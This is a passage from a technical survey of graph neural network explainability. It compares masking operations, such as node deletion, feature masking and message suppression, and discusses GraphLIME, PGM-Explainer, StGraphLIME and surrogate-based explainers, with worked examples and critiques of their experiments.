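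Removing all of a node's edges is equivalent to dropping the node when a message-passing network classifies some other node, since an isolated node can't send that node anything. The two differ in graph classification, where the readout still includes isolated nodes. In *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024) measured the difference by retraining GNNs on graphs that kept only the edges an explainer had ranked highest, then testing them on intact graphs. With very few edges left, the networks still reached 65% accuracy on MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, and 85% on a set of enzymes. Also dropping the nodes that had lost all their edges lowered accuracy to 17% and 65%, but made no noticeable difference on datasets without node features.

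The isolated atoms evidently carried information. But 17% accuracy is far worse than guessing on a two-class dataset like MUTAG, so part of that drop probably comes from training on cut-down graphs and testing on intact ones.

The Shapley explainers in later sections use different operations to remove parts of a graph. *GraphSVX* (2021) isolates absent nodes, while *GNNShap* (2024) deletes absent edges. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) introduces SubgraphX, which sets the features of absent nodes to zero. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) introduced GraphSHAP-IQ in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*. It sets the features of absent nodes to their mean over the graph.

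*GRAPHSHAP* (2022), a different method despite the name, uses small patterns of edges as players. It argues that graphs need no substitute values, because the classifier accepts any graph on the same set of nodes. It proposes either deleting every edge of a masked pattern or toggling the pattern, which deletes the edges that are present and adds those that are missing. Toggling also captures how the absence of an edge affects the model's output. The model will produce an output for the altered graph, but that output may be arbitrary if the training data contained no such graphs.

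### How the ranking can reverse

The choice of operation can change which node comes out as most important. For example, suppose we want to explain the prediction for node t in the path t–a–b, where t has the feature 0 and a and b both have the feature 1. In the first layer of a two-layer network, each node's value becomes its feature plus twice the sum of its neighbours' features. In the second, each node takes the sum of its neighbours' new values. The output for t is then $x_a+2x_b=3$, where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the features of a and b.

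The players are a and b, and t is always present. We can cut absent nodes out of the graph, or keep the graph and set their features to 0:

| Nodes present besides t | Output if absent nodes are cut out | Output if only features are masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 2 |
| a and b | 3 | 3 |

The columns differ only when b is present without a. Removing a from the graph leaves b with no route to t, so b contributes nothing. If only a's feature is set to zero, a still passes on b's message.

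With nodes cut out, a contributes 1 when it is added first and 3 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 2. Node b contributes 0 when added first and 2 when added second, so its value is 1. With features masked, a contributes 1 and b contributes 2 in either order, so their values are 1 and 2. The ranking reverses even though the model, the graph and the prediction are the same. A LIME-style linear fit that weights the four coalitions equally has slopes equal to these Shapley values, so its ranking reverses too.

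Both results satisfy efficiency and both are correct, but they measure different things. Deleting nodes measures how much a node's existence contributes to the prediction, including its role as a bridge, while masking features measures the contribution of the information recorded at the node. Here, a is the only bridge between b and t. If the edges are the players and absent edges are deleted, the outputs match those in the middle column, and t–a gets 2 while a–b gets 1.

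When a distant node is in the coalition but has no path to the target, *GraphSVX* restores a shortest path between them and gives the nodes along it average features. In this example, that puts b back ahead of a.

Masking with the mean feature instead of zeros can hide a node's contribution. The mean on the path is 2/3, so the base value, which is the output with both players masked, is 2/3 + 4/3 = 2. The Shapley values shrink to 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b. If t's feature were also 1, the mean would be 1, masking would change nothing, and both nodes would get 0. This happens in BA-2Motifs, a standard benchmark of artificial graphs that contain either a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle, because every node has a feature vector of all 1s. An explainer that masks with the graph's mean would give every node zero, however accurate the classifier is.

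### Deleting an edge or blocking its message

In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish two ways to remove an edge, structural deletion and message suppression. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, so the network recomputes everything that depends on the graph, such as node degrees and attention weights. Message suppression keeps the edge and all the weights but sets the edge's message to zero.

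Suppose a node averages the messages from its three neighbours, giving each a weight of 1/3. If every message is 6, the node receives 6. We then remove the edges from two of the neighbours. Structural deletion leaves one neighbour, whose message now gets weight 1, so the node still receives 6 and the two edges seem not to matter. Under message suppression, the remaining message keeps its weight of 1/3, so the node receives only 2.

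To find out when the distinction matters, Di Mauro and colleagues write a layer as

$$h_v^{\text{new}}=\phi\Big(h_v,\ \operatorname{AGG}_{(u,v)\in E}\big[c_{uv}\,\psi(h_u,h_v)\big]\Big),$$

where $\psi$ computes the message from $u$ to $v$, $c_{uv}$ is its weight, AGG pools the weighted messages, and $\phi$ updates the node. They prove that deletion and suppression give identical outputs, whichever edges one removes, if every layer meets two conditions:

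- Adding zero messages never changes the result of AGG. A sum meets this condition, but a mean doesn't, because the zeros count in its denominator.
- The weight on a surviving edge doesn't depend on which other edges exist. Constant weights meet this condition, but degree-based weights and attention shares don't.

The proof goes layer by layer. Neither operation changes the initial features, so the messages in the first layer are the same under both. Each surviving message also has the same weight, and the suppressed messages add only zeros, so every node ends the layer with the same representation. The same argument then applies to the next layer. The result also requires that the readout use only the final node representations.

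GIN meets both conditions because it sums unweighted messages. GCN fails the second because its weights depend on degrees, and so does GATv2, a later version of GAT, because its attention shares must sum to one. If AGG is a sum, the two operations differ in the first layer by

$$\Delta_v=\sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U)-c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi(x_u,x_v),$$

where $U$ is the set of removed edges. The whole difference comes from messages on edges that nobody removed. In the example, the one surviving message gives (1 − 1/3) × 6 = 4. A larger change in the weights need not produce a larger difference, because the changes can cancel each other.

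A check on untrained networks and a small graph confirmed the theory. The largest difference between the two operations was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. For GraphSAGE, another GNN architecture, the difference was 0 when the network summed messages and 0.410 when it averaged them with the same parameters.

#### Crossing the explainer with the test

An explainer has to remove edges to rank them, and a deletion test removes them again to score the ranking. Di Mauro and colleagues asked whether a ranking scores better when both use the same kind of removal. They ranked edges with Integrated Gradients, which gives every edge a gate between 0 and 1 and adds up the gradients of the output as the gates open. This method is neither LIME nor SHAP, but it also requires choosing how to remove an edge. Placing the gate before the network computes degrees or attention corresponds to structural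 deletion, and placing it on the finished message corresponds to suppression.

They then removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of edges, recorded how far the score of the predicted class fell, and took the area under that curve. The score was the logit, the raw number that the network later converts into a probability. Write $F_{SM}$ for the area of a ranking built with structural deletion and tested with message suppression, and likewise for the other three combinations. Two comparisons follow:

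$$C_S=F_{SS}-F_{MS},\qquad C_M=F_{MM}-F_{SM}.$$

If $C_S$ is positive, the structural ranking does better on the structural test. If $C_M$ is positive, the message ranking does better on the message test. Matched superiority is the paper's term for both being positive. The sum $D=C_S+C_M$ measures more generally whether the comparison between the rankings depends on the test. If $C_S=2$ and $C_M=-1$, for example, $D$ is 1 even though the structural ranking does better on both tests.

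The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets, five of them real, and GIN, GCN and GATv2 networks with two to five layers. Each combination of dataset and architecture had 40 trained networks, ten for each depth, and each network was tested on up to 50 graphs. GIN was the control, because the theory predicts no difference between deletion and suppression for that architecture. On all nine datasets, the two agreed for GIN to within $10^{-5}$, which is rounding error.

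Di Mauro and colleagues excluded networks that had barely learned their task, which left eleven combinations of a dataset with GCN or GATv2. In ten of them, the comparison between the rankings depended on the test, and in nine of those ten, each ranking did better on the test that matched its construction. The exception was GCN on a dataset where the task is to tell whether two planted patterns are close together or far apart. There the message ranking did better on both tests, by 1.243 under suppression and by 0.112 under deletion. The eleventh combination, GCN on BA-2Motifs, showed no clear effect, with $D$ positive for two-layer networks and negative for deeper ones.

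The counts change somewhat with details that papers often leave out. When the gap between the predicted class and the other classes replaced the logit, $D$ was clearly positive in nine combinations and matched superiority held in eight. The counts also depend on the unit removed. A GNN treats an undirected edge as two arcs, one in each direction, and the main experiment removed them separately. Ranking and removing both arcs together gave a positive $D$ and matched superiority in all eleven combinations.

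The pattern was weaker with GNNExplainer. The version in the PyTorch Geometric software library masks messages after the network has computed its weights, so it corresponds to suppression. The two tests gave its ranking clearly different scores in seven of the eleven combinations. But when Di Mauro and colleagues also built a structural version, matched superiority held in only four. They call this part exploratory because repeated runs on the same graph often produced rather different rankings.

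The paper declines to conclude that either operation is correct, that a larger area means a better explanation, or that its results rank explainers. It also warns that the counts don't estimate how common the effect is elsewhere. All three GATv2 combinations involve molecules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of using molecular data.

The result is still a reason for caution when comparing explainers, because a method may win a deletion test on a GCN partly because it removes edges in the same way as the test. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting the operation, the output, the target class and the unit of removal, and trying both operations when the question doesn't determine which one to use. Deletion is suitable if an investigator wants to know whether an account would still raise an alert without its link to another account. Suppression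 is better for measuring how much the GNN relies on the message that passes between them.

### Untypical graphs and leftover structure

Deleting part of a graph removes it completely, but the remaining graph may be an out-of-distribution input. For example, a molecule that has lost a few atoms or bonds may be chemically impossible. Muschalik and colleagues therefore chose not to use induced subgraphs, and *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* avoids removing nodes because graphs are so sensitive to structural changes.

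Deletion can also make the value function harder to approximate. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, fit a surrogate to a GNN's outputs on sampled coalitions and compute Shapley values from the surrogate. They compared mean features with node removal on 15 molecules of at most 14 atoms, small enough to enumerate every coalition. For single-node Shapley values, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's results and the exact ones was 0.9999 with mean features and 0.989 with removal (1 means exactly proportional). For interactions between pairs of nodes, it was 0.991 with mean features and 0.886 with removal, even though they gave the surrogate more capacity for removal. They attribute the drop to removal changing the routes that messages take, which makes the output less smooth.

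Feature masking avoids broken molecules, but the masked node still relays messages and counts towards its neighbours' degrees. This matters most when the shape of the graph determines the prediction, as in BA-2Motifs. Even setting all features to zero doesn't erase the shape, because most networks add constants in each layer. After one layer, every node can hold the same nonzero number, and a second layer that sums over neighbours then gives a result that depends on how many neighbours each node has. The structure's contribution becomes part of the base value, which isn't attributed to any player.

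The substitute values can also be atypical. If a feature vector marks an atom's element with a single 1, a vector of zeros stands for no element, and a mean vector stands for a mixture such as 60% carbon and 40% hydrogen. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values on a DNN?* (2021), which covers neural networks in general, argues that both zero and mean baselines "introduce additional information" and so can distort Shapley values.

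A simple precaution is to check what the model predicts when everything is masked. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecular models, uses this check to justify the zero baseline for Integrated Gradients, since all its models predict that no pattern is present when every node and edge feature is zero. But the check covers only the empty coalition, and most of the coalitions used to compute a Shapley value are partly masked.

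Heidari and Rabusseau tested whether their surrogate recovers exact Shapley values on small molecules when the baseline is means, zeros or ones. It did for each baseline, with average similarities of at least 0.976. They report that Shapley values are robust to the choice of baseline, but they didn't test whether the three baselines lead to the same attributions. The games seem to differ considerably, since the outputs varied about 30 times as much with ones as with means. Muschalik and colleagues expect different masking strategies to bring out different aspects of a GNN, and leave the comparison to future work.

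Message suppression is a compromise between the two. It keeps the graph normal, but the network still receives combinations of messages and weights that never occurred in training.

### Replacing messages with noise

*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this problem to the use of zeros. Many explainers multiply each message by a mask $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which removes information but also shrinks the message. The network may then react to the unusually small messages instead of the missing information, an effect the paper calls scale drift.

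They measure the scale of a layer by the average squared length of its messages. Let $\eta_e$ be the share of that scale that comes from edge $e$. For fixed inputs to the layer, masking shrinks the scale to a fraction

$$1-\sum_e(1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

of its original value. With ten equally strong messages, five of them masked at $\rho=0.5$, the fraction is 1 − 5 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.625. The formula describes one layer at a time, so it doesn't prove that the loss accumulates in a real network. In their measurements on GCN and GIN, however, the gap persisted or grew from layer to layer.

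Their alternative is to mix the message $m$ with noise:

$$\tilde m=\sqrt{\rho}\,m+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ points in a random direction and is as long as $m$. At $\rho=1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho=0$ only noise remains. The expected squared length is always that of $m$, because the two parts contribute $\rho\lVert m\rVert^2$ and $(1-\rho)\lVert m\rVert^2$ and the cross term averages to zero. Take the message (3, 4), which has length 5, and $\rho=0.36$. Ordinary masking shortens it to (1.08, 1.44), with length 1.8. If the noise happens to be (−4, 3), mixing gives 0.6 × (3, 4) + 0.8 × (−4, 3) = (−1.4, 4.8), which still has length 5.

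Luo, Yin and colleagues took molecules with annotated explanations, kept the messages on the annotated bonds, and either zeroed all other messages or replaced them with noise. On two tasks, predicting whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms, noise changed the representation of the whole graph 70.9% less on average than zeros did. The log-probability of the original prediction also fell 78.8% less with noise.

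Results on four other datasets, in the paper's appendix, are less favourable to noise. The representation moved less with noise than with zeros in seven of eight comparisons and equally far in the eighth. But noise reduced support for the prediction slightly less than zeros did on two datasets and slightly more on the other two. When Luo, Yin and colleagues kept random bonds instead of the annotated ones, noise did more damage than zeros on all four datasets. They accept that keeping the scale stable doesn't guarantee a stable prediction, since random directions can also distort the network's output.

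A smaller disturbance isn't necessarily more informative, either. An explainer needs an operation that does less harm when the important edges are kept than when random ones are. On the task about large rings, the loss with noise was 0.14 when the annotated bonds were kept and 0.13 when the same number of random bonds were. With zeros, the losses were 0.36 and 0.48. The zeros disturbed the network more but separated the two cases better, which makes them more informative, at least if the GNN relies on the annotated bonds.

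NICE learns one $\rho$ per edge instead of using the noise in this raw form. It chooses these values to keep the prediction intact under repeated draws of noise while restoring as few messages as possible. It then scores each edge by how much restoring its message reduces the damage. Across eight molecular tasks with GIN classifiers, NICE matched the annotated bonds better on average than the nine methods it was compared with. This test relies on human-provided answers, so it has the weakness that Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out. Luo, Yin and colleagues stress that their noise isn't a smoother version of deletion. A NICE score measures how much a message's content helps to restore the prediction, so it can differ from a Shapley value based on deleted edges without either being wrong.

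## LIME-style surrogates for graphs

A LIME-style method that perturbs a graph needs one of the masking operations from the previous section and has that operation's side effects. GraphLIME avoids masking by using the real nodes around the target as its samples. Other methods perturb the graph, so they can score nodes and edges as well.

### How GraphLIME works

Huang and colleagues designed GraphLIME to find the features behind a node's predicted class. It has four steps:

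1. Collect the target node and all nodes within $N$ links of it ($N=2$ in their experiments).
2. Record each node's features and the prediction that the GNN already makes for it.
3. Fit HSIC Lasso to these pairs, which gives each feature a coefficient of zero or more.
4. Return the $K$ features with the largest coefficients.

*High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso* (Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2012) introduced HSIC Lasso, a method for choosing a few informative features out of thousands. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other, whatever the shape of the relation. The idea is that if predictions depend on a feature, nodes with similar values of that feature should tend to have similar predictions.

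For each feature $k$, the method builds a table of how similar every pair of nodes is on that feature, and it builds another table for the predictions:

$$K^{(k)}_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{(x_i^{(k)}-x_j^{(k)})^2}{2\sigma_x^2}\right),\qquad L_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right).$$

An entry is 1 if the two nodes are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ more. The method then centres each table so that its rows and columns sum to zero, and scales all tables to the same norm, which gives $\bar K^{(k)}$ and $\bar L$. The normalised score, NHSIC, is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two such tables. It is 1 if the tables are identical and near 0 if the two quantities are unrelated. The original HSIC Lasso skipped the scaling, but *Ultra High-Dimensional Nonlinear Feature Selection for Big Biological Data* (2016) points out that raw HSIC values are not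 comparable between features.

HSIC Lasso approximates the prediction table by a weighted sum of the feature tables:

$$\min_{\beta\ge 0}\ \frac12\Big\lVert \bar L-\sum_{k}\beta_k\bar K^{(k)}\Big\rVert_F^2+\rho\sum_k\beta_k,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\rho$ sets how strongly the method penalises coefficients. Expanding the square turns the first term into

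$$\frac12\sum_{k,m}\beta_k\beta_m\,\text{NHSIC}(f_k,f_m)-\sum_k\beta_k\,\text{NHSIC}(f_k,y)+\frac12,$$

where $f_k$ lists the nodes' values of feature $k$. The middle term rewards features that vary with the predictions, and the double sum discourages choosing two features that carry the same information.

Take a neighbourhood of four papers:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
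| GNN's probability for the class | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Contains word A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Contains word B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Contains word C | yes | yes | yes | no |

When two quantities each take only two values, their NHSIC equals their squared correlation. The NHSIC with the prediction is therefore 1 for word A, 0 for B and 1/3 for C. With $\rho=0.1$, A gets a coefficient of 0.9, and B and C get 0. C's coefficient is 0 because A already accounts for C's association with the predictions.

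### How far the analogy with LIME goes

Huang and colleagues call GraphLIME a nonlinear graph variant of LIME. Like LIME, it treats the model as a black box and fits a sparse surrogate to nearby samples. It measures the association between inputs and outputs across neighbouring nodes, rather than changing the input and observing how the output responds, as LIME does.

Suppose a word D occurs in the same papers as A, but the GNN uses only A. The two words have identical tables, so any split of the 0.9 between them fits equally well, and D could get all of it. LIME would switch the words off separately, which would show that D has no effect. GraphLIME resembles conditional Shapley values here, since both can credit a feature that the model ignores.

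The coefficients also have no sign. A word that occurs only in papers 3 and 4 has the same table as A, although it goes with low probabilities instead of high ones. GraphLIME therefore can't answer questions about whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction. For example, *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues, 2025) examines whether variables such as land use raise or lower the number of plant–pollinator links that a GNN predicts.

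A feature that all the neighbours share cannot get a meaningful coefficient, because its centred table contains only zeros. If every paper within two links contains the word "genetic", and the GNN classes them all as work on genetic algorithms for that reason, GraphLIME can only draw its explanation from the words that vary between those papers.

GraphLIME doesn't give the target any special weight either. Suppose one paper is linked to 20 others, which have no further links. All 21 papers lie within two links of one another, so GraphLIME fits the same data for each. Explanations of the same output, such as the probability of a particular class, are therefore identical for all 21. *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* (2026) notes that pooling the neighbourhood averages out noise peculiar to single nodes. But the explanation then describes the neighbourhood and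 may miss what is unusual about the target.

The graph only determines which nodes to include. By default, the tables compare every pair of nodes in the neighbourhood, linked or not. Huang and colleagues mention multiplying the tables by the adjacency matrix so that only linked pairs count, but they don't do this in their paper. Neither version scores edges, so GraphLIME cannot show that a prediction depends on one citation.

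In return, every sample is a real node, so there are no out-of-distribution inputs. A node classifier can compute all the predictions the explanation needs in one pass. The fitting problem is convex, so a solver can find the global optimum, while LIME's result depends on its random draw of perturbations.

A nonlinear fit with HSIC can detect that predictions are high for medium values of a feature and low for both extremes, which a straight line would miss. But HSIC Lasso gives each feature its own table, so it can overlook joint effects. If the GNN gave a high probability only to papers with exactly one of the words A and B (papers 2 and 3), neither word alone would correlate with the prediction, and both would get a weight of 0.

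Small neighbourhoods are another problem. Papers in Cora have four links on average. If a paper has four neighbours and each of those has three more, GraphLIME has 17 samples, counting the paper itself, to choose among 1,433 words. If several words occur in the same paper and in none of the other 16, GraphLIME cannot distinguish them.

### The experiments on Cora and Pubmed

Huang and colleagues tested GraphLIME on GraphSAGE and GAT networks that classified papers in Cora and Pubmed. Pubmed has 19,717 papers in three classes. Each paper has 500 features, which are word weights rather than the on/off values used in Cora.

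In its first experiment, "GraphLIME: Local Interpretable Model Explanations for Graph Neural Networks" added 10 random features to every node, trained the networks to a test accuracy above 80%, and explained the predictions for 200 test nodes. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer selected almost none of these random features. LIME usually selected one to four of them, about as many as an explainer that chose features at random.

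This favours GraphLIME only if the networks ignored the noise. A network with 80% accuracy may have learned to use some of it, in which case a faithful explanation should include it. This experiment counts noise in an explanation as the explainer's mistake, but another of their experiments treats it as evidence about the model. They trained pairs of networks on data with 10 noise features and guessed that the more accurate network was the one with fewer noise features in its explanations. This guess was right more often with GraphLIME than with LIME or GNNExplainer, which did only slightly better than chance.

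The remaining experiment asked whether explanations help people decide which predictions to trust. Huang and colleagues marked a random 30% of features as untrustworthy. A prediction was truly untrustworthy if it changed when they removed all of these features. A simulated user then judged each prediction from its explanation alone. The table gives the F1 score for identifying trustworthy predictions, which combines precision and recall, for explanations of 10 features:

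| Explainer | The user distrusts a prediction if | Cora, GraphSAGE | Cora, GAT | Pubmed, GraphSAGE | Pubmed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | a linear approximation changes its prediction | 95.3 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| LIME | a linear approximation changes its prediction | 89.3 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 79.1 |
| GNNExplainer | the explanation lists any untrustworthy feature | 77.6 | 73.7 | 79.5 | 70.8 |
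| Greedy removal | the explanation lists any untrustworthy feature | 71.7 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Random | the explanation lists any untrustworthy feature | 40.4 | 37.1 | 21.9 | 36.2 |

The user judged the explainers by different rules. For GraphLIME and LIME, the user removed the explanation's untrustworthy features from a linear approximation and checked whether its prediction changed. For the others, the user distrusted a prediction if its explanation contained even one untrustworthy feature, however little that feature contributed. The second rule is much stricter, since 97% of random lists of 10 features would contain at least one untrustworthy feature. At that rate, the random explainer should score below 6, so the experiment must have differed in some way from its description.

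The lead over GNNExplainer is therefore hard to interpret. The comparison with LIME is fairer because both had the same user. GraphLIME beat LIME by 5 to 22 points, depending on the dataset, network and explanation length. The gap was always larger on Pubmed than on Cora, which is expected if the nonlinear fit helps, because Cora's features are on/off and a linear function can fit the effect of a single on/off feature exactly. But none of the three experiments measured how much a prediction changes when the features that GraphLIME selected are removed.

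### Bounds on unfaithfulness and instability

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, tried to establish mathematically how badly an explainer can fail. To measure unfaithfulness, they create a set $\mathcal K$ of slightly perturbed versions of the target node $u$. They run the GNN on each version with and without the explanation's mask, and average the distance between the two vectors of class probabilities. For GraphLIME they state the bound

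$$\text{unfaithfulness}\ \le\ \gamma\,\frac{1+|\mathcal K|}{|\mathcal K|}\,\big\lVert(\mathbf 1-r_u)\circ x_u\big\rVert_2.$$

The vector $r_u$ is 1 for selected features and 0 for the rest, so the last factor is the length of the part of $x_u$ that the explanation leaves out. The constant $\gamma$ reflects how strongly the network's weights and activation functions can amplify a change.

The bound means that removing few features can change the model's output only a little. It doesn't show that GraphLIME selects the right features. If a paper contains 20 words and the explanation keeps 4, the last factor is $\sqrt{16}=4$ whichever words are kept, so 4 words chosen at random would have the same bound. Two probability vectors are never more than $\sqrt2$ apart, so in this case the bound is informative only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.35. The mask also covers only the target's own features,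 although GraphLIME selects features from the whole neighbourhood.

The proof also has a gap. One step replaces a sum of lengths with the length of the sum, which can be smaller because random noise cancels out. If a paper contains none of the omitted words, the bound is 0, but the two outputs generally differ because the perturbations add noise to those words' entries and the mask removes it. A correct bound needs an extra term for this noise, which is negligible only if the perturbations are tiny. For deeper networks, $\gamma$ also omits the influence a node's features have by travelling to a neighbour and back.

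On a graph of German bank customers, none of the nine explainers exceeded its bound on unfaithfulness. Ranking the explainers by bound and by measured unfaithfulness gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.72. This suggests the bounds are a rough guide to differences between explainers, but not to whether an explainer picked the right features.

The second result concerns instability, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. For GraphLIME's coefficient of feature $k$, Agarwal and colleagues state

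$$\lVert\beta_k'-\beta_k\rVert_F\ \le\ \gamma_2\cdot\operatorname{tr}\left(\Big(\frac{1}{\mathbf e^{\top}W^{-1}\mathbf e}\Big)^{-1}-I\right),$$

where $W$ describes how noise alters the feature's similarity table, $\mathbf e$ is a vector of ones, and $\gamma_2$ doesn't depend on the noise. The proof leaves out the sparsity penalty and assumes that the similarity tables are invertible matrices. GraphLIME's centred tables never are, because their rows sum to zero. Even before centring, any two papers that contain the same word have identical rows in its table. The theorem therefore doesn't cover GraphLIME as Huang and colleagues run it, and measured stability varies widely. Agarwal and colleagues found an instability of 0.05 on Cora, compared with 0.18 for random feature masks, but 0.44 on Pubmed, where random masks again scored 0.18.

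### Edge-level LIME

Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021), in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods*, stay closer to the original LIME. They perturb an edge by multiplying the messages along it by a number between 0 and 1, which is a partial form of message suppression. After running the GNN on many such perturbations, they fit a Lasso regression that predicts the output from the edge weights. For a graph with $n$ edges, a sample with weights $x_k$ counts with weight

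$$\exp\left(-\frac{(n-\lVert x_k\rVert_1)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

so it counts less the more message weight it has lost in total, whichever edges lost it. The coefficients then score the edges, with a sign.

The results depended heavily on the task. When a GNN had to recognise aromatic molecules, LIME's highest-ranked edges included 99% of the bonds in the benzene ring, compared with 44% for GNNExplainer and 36% for random scores. On BA-shapes, an artificial graph with 80 five-node "houses" attached to a random network, LIME found 67% of the relevant edges, while GNNExplainer found 87%. Kasanishi and colleagues point out that the nodes in BA-shapes have no informative features, so scaling the messages removes little information.

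They also deleted the five top-ranked edges one by one and recorded how far the prediction fell, using Cora, a co-author network and a network of products bought together. LIME did much better than GNNExplainer on all three, but no better than deleting each edge in turn and ranking edges by the drop. Kasanishi and colleagues attribute LIME's success to accounting for interactions, since it perturbs several edges at once. This is doubtful, because deleting edges singly ignores interactions and did equally well. LIME had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 1.0 seconds per explanation instead of 3.6 on Cora, and 79 seconds instead of 705 on the product network.

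### PGM-Explainer

*PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) uses a Bayesian network as the surrogate instead of a linear model, because a node may matter only in combination with others. A Bayesian network is a diagram of arrows between variables, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. It can express, for example, that masking one node changes the prediction only if another node is also masked.

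PGM-Explainer masks random sets of nodes by giving them the graph's mean features. For node classification, it records which nodes it masked and which nodes' predictions changed significantly. It then tests which nodes are statistically dependent on the target, discards most of the others, and searches for the Bayesian network that best fits the remaining data without being too complex. In one example, the Bayesian network put the probability that a node would keep its predicted role at 47.2% with no information about its neighbours and 65.8% with information about one of them.

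Vu and Thai prove that the selected nodes include all those that carry information about the target's prediction, provided that the perturbed data have a perfect map. A perfect map is a Bayesian network whose arrows encode exactly the independencies in the data. Some joint effects violate this assumption. For example, if PGM-Explainer masks each of two nodes half the time and the prediction changes only when exactly one of them is masked, neither node alone is associated with the change, so the pairwise tests miss both. The theorem also assumes that the tests make no errors, and it applies to the GNN's behaviour on masked graphs, which may be out of distribution.

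PGM-Explainer outperformed the other explainers in Vu and Thai's comparisons. On an artificial dataset in which no single neighbour reveals a node's role, it identified 95% of the relevant nodes, compared with 74% for Vu and Thai's own adaptation of SHAP to graphs and 61% for GNNExplainer. On a network of Bitcoin traders who rate one another, they counted an account in the explanation as correct if it had rated the target positively. PGM-Explainer's precision for its top three accounts was 0.87, against 0.54 for SHAP and 0.38 for GNNExplainer. The Bitcoin comparison is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the GNN may also have learned from negative ratings or from accounts that never rated the target. A test in which ten people scored explanations of digit classifications is also closer to a test of plausibility.

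### Selecting nodes and subgraphs with HSIC Lasso

In *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC*, Toyokuni and Yamada (2023) consider it a major limitation that GraphLIME explains only features. Their method, StGraphLIME, also uses HSIC Lasso, but fits it to perturbed copies of one graph instead of to neighbouring nodes. Each input variable records whether a copy contains a particular node or edge. A node gets a high coefficient if the GNN's outputs differ between copies with and without it, so StGraphLIME, unlike GraphLIME, measures how the GNN responds to changes in the graph.

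The basic version scores each node separately. A second version groups nodes in advance, for example by random walks or by the functional groups of a molecule, and selects whole groups. A third needs no groups and uses the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_{v}\alpha_v+\mu\sum_{(u,v)\in E}|\alpha_u-\alpha_v|,$$

where $\alpha_v$ is the coefficient of node $v$. The second sum pushes linked nodes towards similar scores, so that connected regions stand out.

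Toyokuni and Yamada tested whether StGraphLIME finds two important nodes that are far apart. Each graph consisted of two connected rings, and a ring could have a hub, an extra node linked to every other node in that ring. A graph was positive if it had at least one hub, so removing one of two hubs might not change the prediction. Toyokuni and Yamada removed four nodes at a time, which sometimes eliminated both hubs. StGraphLIME ranked the two hubs first and second in 75–83% of graphs, depending on the version. SubgraphX, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer never did. SubgraphX usually found one hub, but it returns only connected subgraphs, so it cannot pick out two separate nodes. On the MUTAG molecules, which have no planted answer, SubgraphX had the best fidelity and StGraphLIME came second.

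The number of samples needed is a serious constraint. Toyokuni and Yamada estimate that the method needs $\binom nK2^K$ perturbed graphs to detect any important set of up to $K$ nodes in a graph of $n$ nodes. For pairs in a graph of 20 nodes, this is 190 × 4 = 760, nearly four times the 201 samples they used in most experiments. With too few samples, unimportant nodes can get high scores by chance. For molecules, they added noise to the features instead of removing nodes, to avoid out-of-distribution graphs.

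*QGraphLIME* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025) adapts the method to quantum graph neural networks, whose outputs vary randomly between measurements. It fits many HSIC surrogates and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree.

### Using another GNN as the surrogate

A surrogate can also be a neural network. *RelEx* (2020) trains a differentiable model to imitate the original on perturbations around one node, and uses this model to learn which parts of the graph matter. It needs only the original model's outputs, so it also works for models without gradients. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, use a surrogate GNN to deal with out-of-distribution inputs. They alternate between finding explanation subgraphs and training the surrogate on graphs weighted to emphasise those subgraphs, so it learns to handle the small, sparse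 inputs that explainers produce. They report better explanations on several benchmarks.

These surrogates can approximate a GNN more closely than a linear model can, but they are no easier to interpret than the GNN, so they also need an explainer. Its explanation may be faithful to the surrogate but not to the original model. This can happen even when the two models agree closely on ordinary graphs, because two networks can make the same predictions in different ways.

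## Shapley values for single nodes, features and edges

The explainers GraphSVX and GNNShap apply KernelSHAP's weighted regression to graphs. GraphSVX uses the target's features and the other nodes as players, while GNNShap uses edges. Both must handle a very large number of coalitions. The features of a single Cora paper alone allow $2^{1433}$ coalitions.

### How GraphSVX works

Duval and Malliaros, who introduced *GraphSVX*, explain the prediction for a target node in five steps:

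1. Choose a coalition of the target's features and the other nodes. The target itself is always present.
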